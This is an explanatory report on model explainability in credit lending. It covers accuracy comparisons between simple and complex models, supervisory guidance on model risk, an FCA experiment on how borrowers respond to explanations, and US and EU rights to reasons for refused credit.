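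*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. It follows similar comparisons, including an influential one by Stefan Lessmann and others in 2015. Over the years, these studies established combinations of decision trees as the strongest method, while logistic regression remained the industry's reference model.

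CatBoost, in the table below, is a method of this kind, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. TabPFN-3 is newer and harder to inspect. Its developers train it in advance on many other data tables. It then takes a lender's past loans as input and predicts the outcomes of new ones without further training.

| Data | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
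| All 14 sets | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| Only 750 records per set | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

On average, the complex models did better, and TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 sets. But the advantage varied a lot. With 750 records, CatBoost was barely ahead, and when defaults were very rare, it fell slightly behind. The researchers created the last two rows by removing defaults from six large sets, so real portfolios with few defaults may behave differently. Not every opaque model was accurate. XGBoost, another popular tree method, averaged only 0.725, and a neural network called TabNet scored just below logistic regression.

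The AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers. A lender that sets interest rates or capital reserves also needs to estimate the level of risk accurately, and the simple model did this best. Its average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual default rate. TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate on all 14 sets, by 1.4 points on average, and CatBoost overestimated it by 1.3. A lender that knows about such errors can correct them in a separate step.

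The comparison may also be a little unfair to logistic regression. In a conventional scorecard, analysts group the values of each input into categories and give each category a number based on its default record, which lets the model fit curved relationships. Rudin has this kind of preparation in mind, but Baesens and colleagues used a standard procedure for all the data and did not describe any such step.

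Blattner and Spiess found a gap of similar size, with an AUC of 0.820 for logistic regression and 0.871 for XGBoost. However, the logistic model used 44 inputs and XGBoost used 652, so the difference reflects both the method and the amount of information. A small neural network with the logistic model's 44 inputs scored lower, at 0.802. One participating company submitted a model with only 20 inputs, designed to be easier to interpret. The results are anonymous, but no company's model scored below 0.844, so this one must have closed nearly half the gap or more.

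*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), by other researchers, also describes a compromise. They used a black box to find the most useful inputs, then trained readable models on those alone. They report cutting the number of inputs by more than 80% without losing accuracy. One of the readable models was a logistic regression with extra terms found by small decision trees. These terms let it represent combinations like the low income and missed payment above while keeping its weights visible.

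### When the gap matters to a lender

CatBoost, the more complex model, scores 0.035 higher than logistic regression on average, which means it correctly orders about 35 more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower. The lender benefits only from applicants whom the two models would place on opposite sides of its cut-off. There may be hardly any such applicants at a small lender with a few hundred past loans, but a great many at a large card issuer.

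FinRegLab (2025) found that machine learning and data on customers' cash flow could both widen access to credit without increasing lenders' default risk, and that machine learning helped more. According to FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025), if 4% more borrowers across the US market counted as creditworthy, lenders would open roughly two million more credit card accounts and 152,000 more mortgages a year.

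Lenders are not free to choose any point on the trade-off. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025 and found that they regarded both accuracy and regulatory compliance as non-negotiable. Ease of understanding affected whether people trusted and used a system. Twenty interviews cannot represent the industry, but the answers are consistent with what banks do. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression had become the industry standard by the 1990s, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending since.

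## What explanations do for borrowers and supervisors

Lenders have stayed with simple models partly because other people can ask them to explain their decisions. Boukherouaa and colleagues point to applicants, who may want to know why a lender refused them credit, and auditors, who can check results more easily if someone can explain what produced them. Opacity can also undermine trust in a model, which matters in an industry that depends on public confidence. A machine-learning model may pick up correlations whose cause nobody knows, so even its owner may struggle to explain why those correlations should continue to hold.

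Boukherouaa and co-authors give another reason for explainability, which concerns the wider credit market. When default rates fall, banks lend more, and the extra credit can push defaults down further for a while. Automated models could speed up this loop and, because they are hard to explain, hide it. A supervisor who knew only that every loan had passed the model might not notice that credit was loosening across the market.

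In their 2023 note, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa go further and write that financial firms must be able to explain their decisions internally and to outsiders, including supervisors. This duty covers how firms develop and market products, manage risk, deal with customers and comply with rules against money laundering. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa do not say which laws impose it.

### Why generative AI is harder to explain

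Shabsigh and Boukherouaa argue that two of the features they link to bias also make generative AI harder to explain. The training data is so broad that nobody can reliably trace an output back to it, and the probabilities behind each answer come from many layers and a huge number of parameters. If a language model writes that an applicant's employer is in financial trouble, the statement might come from a news article, from a blend of several texts about other companies, or from no source at all.

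They conclude that people should make the decisions and take responsibility for them, with generative AI only advising, because it produces text and not decisions. The firm still has to know how the model generates its advice and what its limits are. That is a lot to ask, since they call the available explanation techniques unsatisfactory in the same passage.

At the end of 2026, researchers can turn some of a language model's internal activity into readable text. The AI company Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but Jack Lindsey, in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard. Fully explaining how these models work has proved so difficult that Lindsey's team at Anthropic now gives priority to safety work that should be useful sooner.

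Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's written reasoning can look human without reflecting how it reached its answer. They also point out that a language model chooses each word partly at random. The model could therefore give different advice on the same loan file if asked twice, and any explanation would have to account for that.

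The distinction between text and decisions has become less clear since 2023, because an AI agent can carry out what it writes. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, surveyed firms about agents in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents. For 46% of firms, some agents could act within predefined rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes. Most firms are still doing roughly what Shabsigh and Boukherouaa advised, at least formally, but the survey does not show how often the person in charge overrules the machine.

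### Can borrowers spot a wrong decision?

An explanation might help an applicant challenge a mistake. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 8,860 UK adults, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note for the FCA.

Each participant saw five credit applications, each with the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were the applicant and to accept or challenge the decision. They warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for each correct answer. The researchers had built the algorithm, a simple decision tree, from real credit files to predict missed payments over the next 12 months.

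One approval and one refusal were correct, and the other three decisions were wrongful refusals. One of the three resulted from incorrect data, as the algorithm had recorded a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. The other two resulted from errors of logic. In one, the algorithm looked only at debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit. In the other, it ignored relevant details, including an income of £280,000. Participants could catch the data error by comparing two entries, but to catch the logic errors they had to decide that the algorithm's reasoning was unsound.

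The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where they came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The second showed only the inputs that the algorithm considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The percentages below, some of which come from rounded differences, are the shares of participants who judged correctly:

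| Explanation | Incorrect data | Relied on one input | Ignored relevant inputs | All five decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% |
| Important inputs | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% |
| Combination | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% |
| Combination and exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% |

Explaining how the algorithm worked helped people slightly with spotting incorrect data but made errors of logic much harder to detect. Showing the exact rule did the most harm. Adding it to the combined explanation cut the share of correct answers by 12 percentage points when the algorithm relied on one input, and by 5 points when it ignored relevant inputs. On the latter error, people who saw the rule did considerably worse than the 50 percent they would have got by guessing.

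The overall scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80% without reading any explanations. The results for individual errors are more informative.

Participants who saw the more detailed explanations were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to identify the most important input. They were 4 to 6 points more likely to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision, although they were worse at challenging one on average. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the lender's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. That explanation is plausible, especially given the effect of the exact rule, but they say they did not design the experiment to test it.

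An online test cannot show what people do after a real refusal. A real applicant has more at stake and may know of circumstances that no profile contains, but may not realize that the lender could be wrong. Even someone who spots an error might not complain, and the lender might not correct it. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether these explanations were better than none. Its decision tree was also far simpler than a model with hundreds of inputs. The researchers used their own predictions to determine which decisions counted as wrong, but a lender could reasonably refuse some of the same people for other reasons.

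Even so, the results cast doubt on the assumption that more explanation means more protection. A lender's clear explanation of a bad rule may make a refusal easier for the applicant to accept.

### How much should supervisors demand?

Boukherouaa and colleagues suggested in 2021 that regulators explore different levels of explainability, depending on the impact of a model's outcome or the rules that govern the model. A model that sorts customers' emails would need less explanation than one that rejects mortgage applications. They did not say how many levels there should be, or what a lender would have to show at each.

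Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models, from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Explainability appeared by name in only a couple of them, and the guidance tended to focus on models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, the funds they must hold against losses.

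The requirement to explain models was usually implicit. Directors had to understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers had to document its logic and assumptions, and independent validators had to judge whether it was sound. A bank would struggle to meet these requirements for a neural network with thousands of interacting parameters.

Under the guidance, banks must examine riskier models more closely, and a model's complexity raises its risk rating. Supervisors therefore demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. The 2021 proposal would have the same result whenever a bank used a complex model for an important decision.

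Authorities disagreed about models that banks buy from outside. The US guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models, and Japan's allowed validation based on the best information available. Under the stricter Emirati standards, a bank that did not fully understand a bought-in model had to consider it unfit for purpose. None of the guidance explicitly covered what a bank owes the customers its models affect.

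After-the-fact explanations, such as Shapley values, cannot fully close the gap. Rudin criticized them as unfaithful, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that they may change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct, so a supervisor has little to go on except plausibility, and a misleading explanation can look plausible too.

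They recommend using several methods and fitting the explanation to its audience. A validator may need to know how a model behaves overall. An applicant might get more from a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the result. For example, the lender would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

#### The case for accepting less

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes accept less explainability in return for better performance. As a first step, supervisors could require a bank to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing them in various scenarios. A bolder step would be to allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. They argue that banning such models could stop banks from managing risk better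 and improving services for customers.

The exemption's safeguards would include frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, continuous monitoring, human oversight and stronger control of data. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme conditions. Where a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank should be ready to withdraw the model quickly. For capital calculations, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of loan or set a stricter limit on how far these models can reduce a bank's required capital.

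This bargain is reasonable for risks that fall on the bank. If a model underestimates defaults, monitoring will eventually reveal it, and extra capital can absorb some of the loss. The bargain is less convincing for applicants, because a model can be accurate on average and stable in every test and still refuse a particular person for a bad reason. Human oversight may not help much either if staff respond to a model's stated logic as participants in the FCA experiment did, though nobody has shown that they do. A small lender may gain little accuracy from a complex model and might also have little to offer in return for the exemption.

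The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose 2025 guidance Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize, is more cautious. It suggests that insurers consider a simpler model when an AI system poses high risks or the tools for explaining the system have limitations.

Banks and insurers saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules at roundtables held in late 2025 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). In similar sessions, chief risk officers discussed how to apply the existing principles on model risk, including explainability, and the authority planned to repeat these talks in 2026.

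### How well firms understand their own AI

In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the next survey in the series. In it, only 24% of firms said they understood systems from outside suppliers in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

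The 34% figure covers all the AI a firm uses and the 24% figure covers only what it buys in, so the drop does not prove that understanding has got worse. But DIGIT reports that bought-in systems made up 53% of the systems firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Limited transparency was a major constraint on using outside AI for 34% of respondents. If UK supervisors applied the Emirati standard, many of these bought-in systems would presumably fail it.

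The survey also casts doubt on the safeguards meant to make up for poor explainability. Of the firms that answered in full, 94% had a firm-wide policy or set of principles on AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. The detailed answers are self-reported and come from 105 firms, and firms with weak controls may have been less willing to take part.

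### What borrowers can demand

In the United States, an applicant can find out why a lender refused credit, whatever kind of model the lender used. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving accurate reasons. The bureau's 2025 proposal to narrow liability for discrimination did not include changes to the notice requirement.

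The official commentary on Regulation B says these notices need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and the choice of comparison group can change the main reason, as it does with Shapley values. Of the applicants in the FCA experiment, the one with the false debt-collection record would probably benefit from such a notice, but the one whose income the algorithm ignored might not, because a list of reasons for refusal does not show what the lender failed to consider.

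European Union law gives people a broader right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The person was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. This is close to the counterfactual that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

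This right can conflict with the advice that people should make the final decision. If a loan officer actually makes the decision, it is no longer fully automated, and the applicant may lose the right to this explanation. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court narrowed this gap by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

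The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, narrows the gap further. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. When a lender's assessment relies even partly on automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the decision.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires controls on their data, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act also lets people ask for the main elements of a decision based on a high-risk system and the part the system played in it, even if a person made the decision. Because this right depends on the high-risk classification, borrowers probably cannot rely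 on it until the postponed rules take effect.
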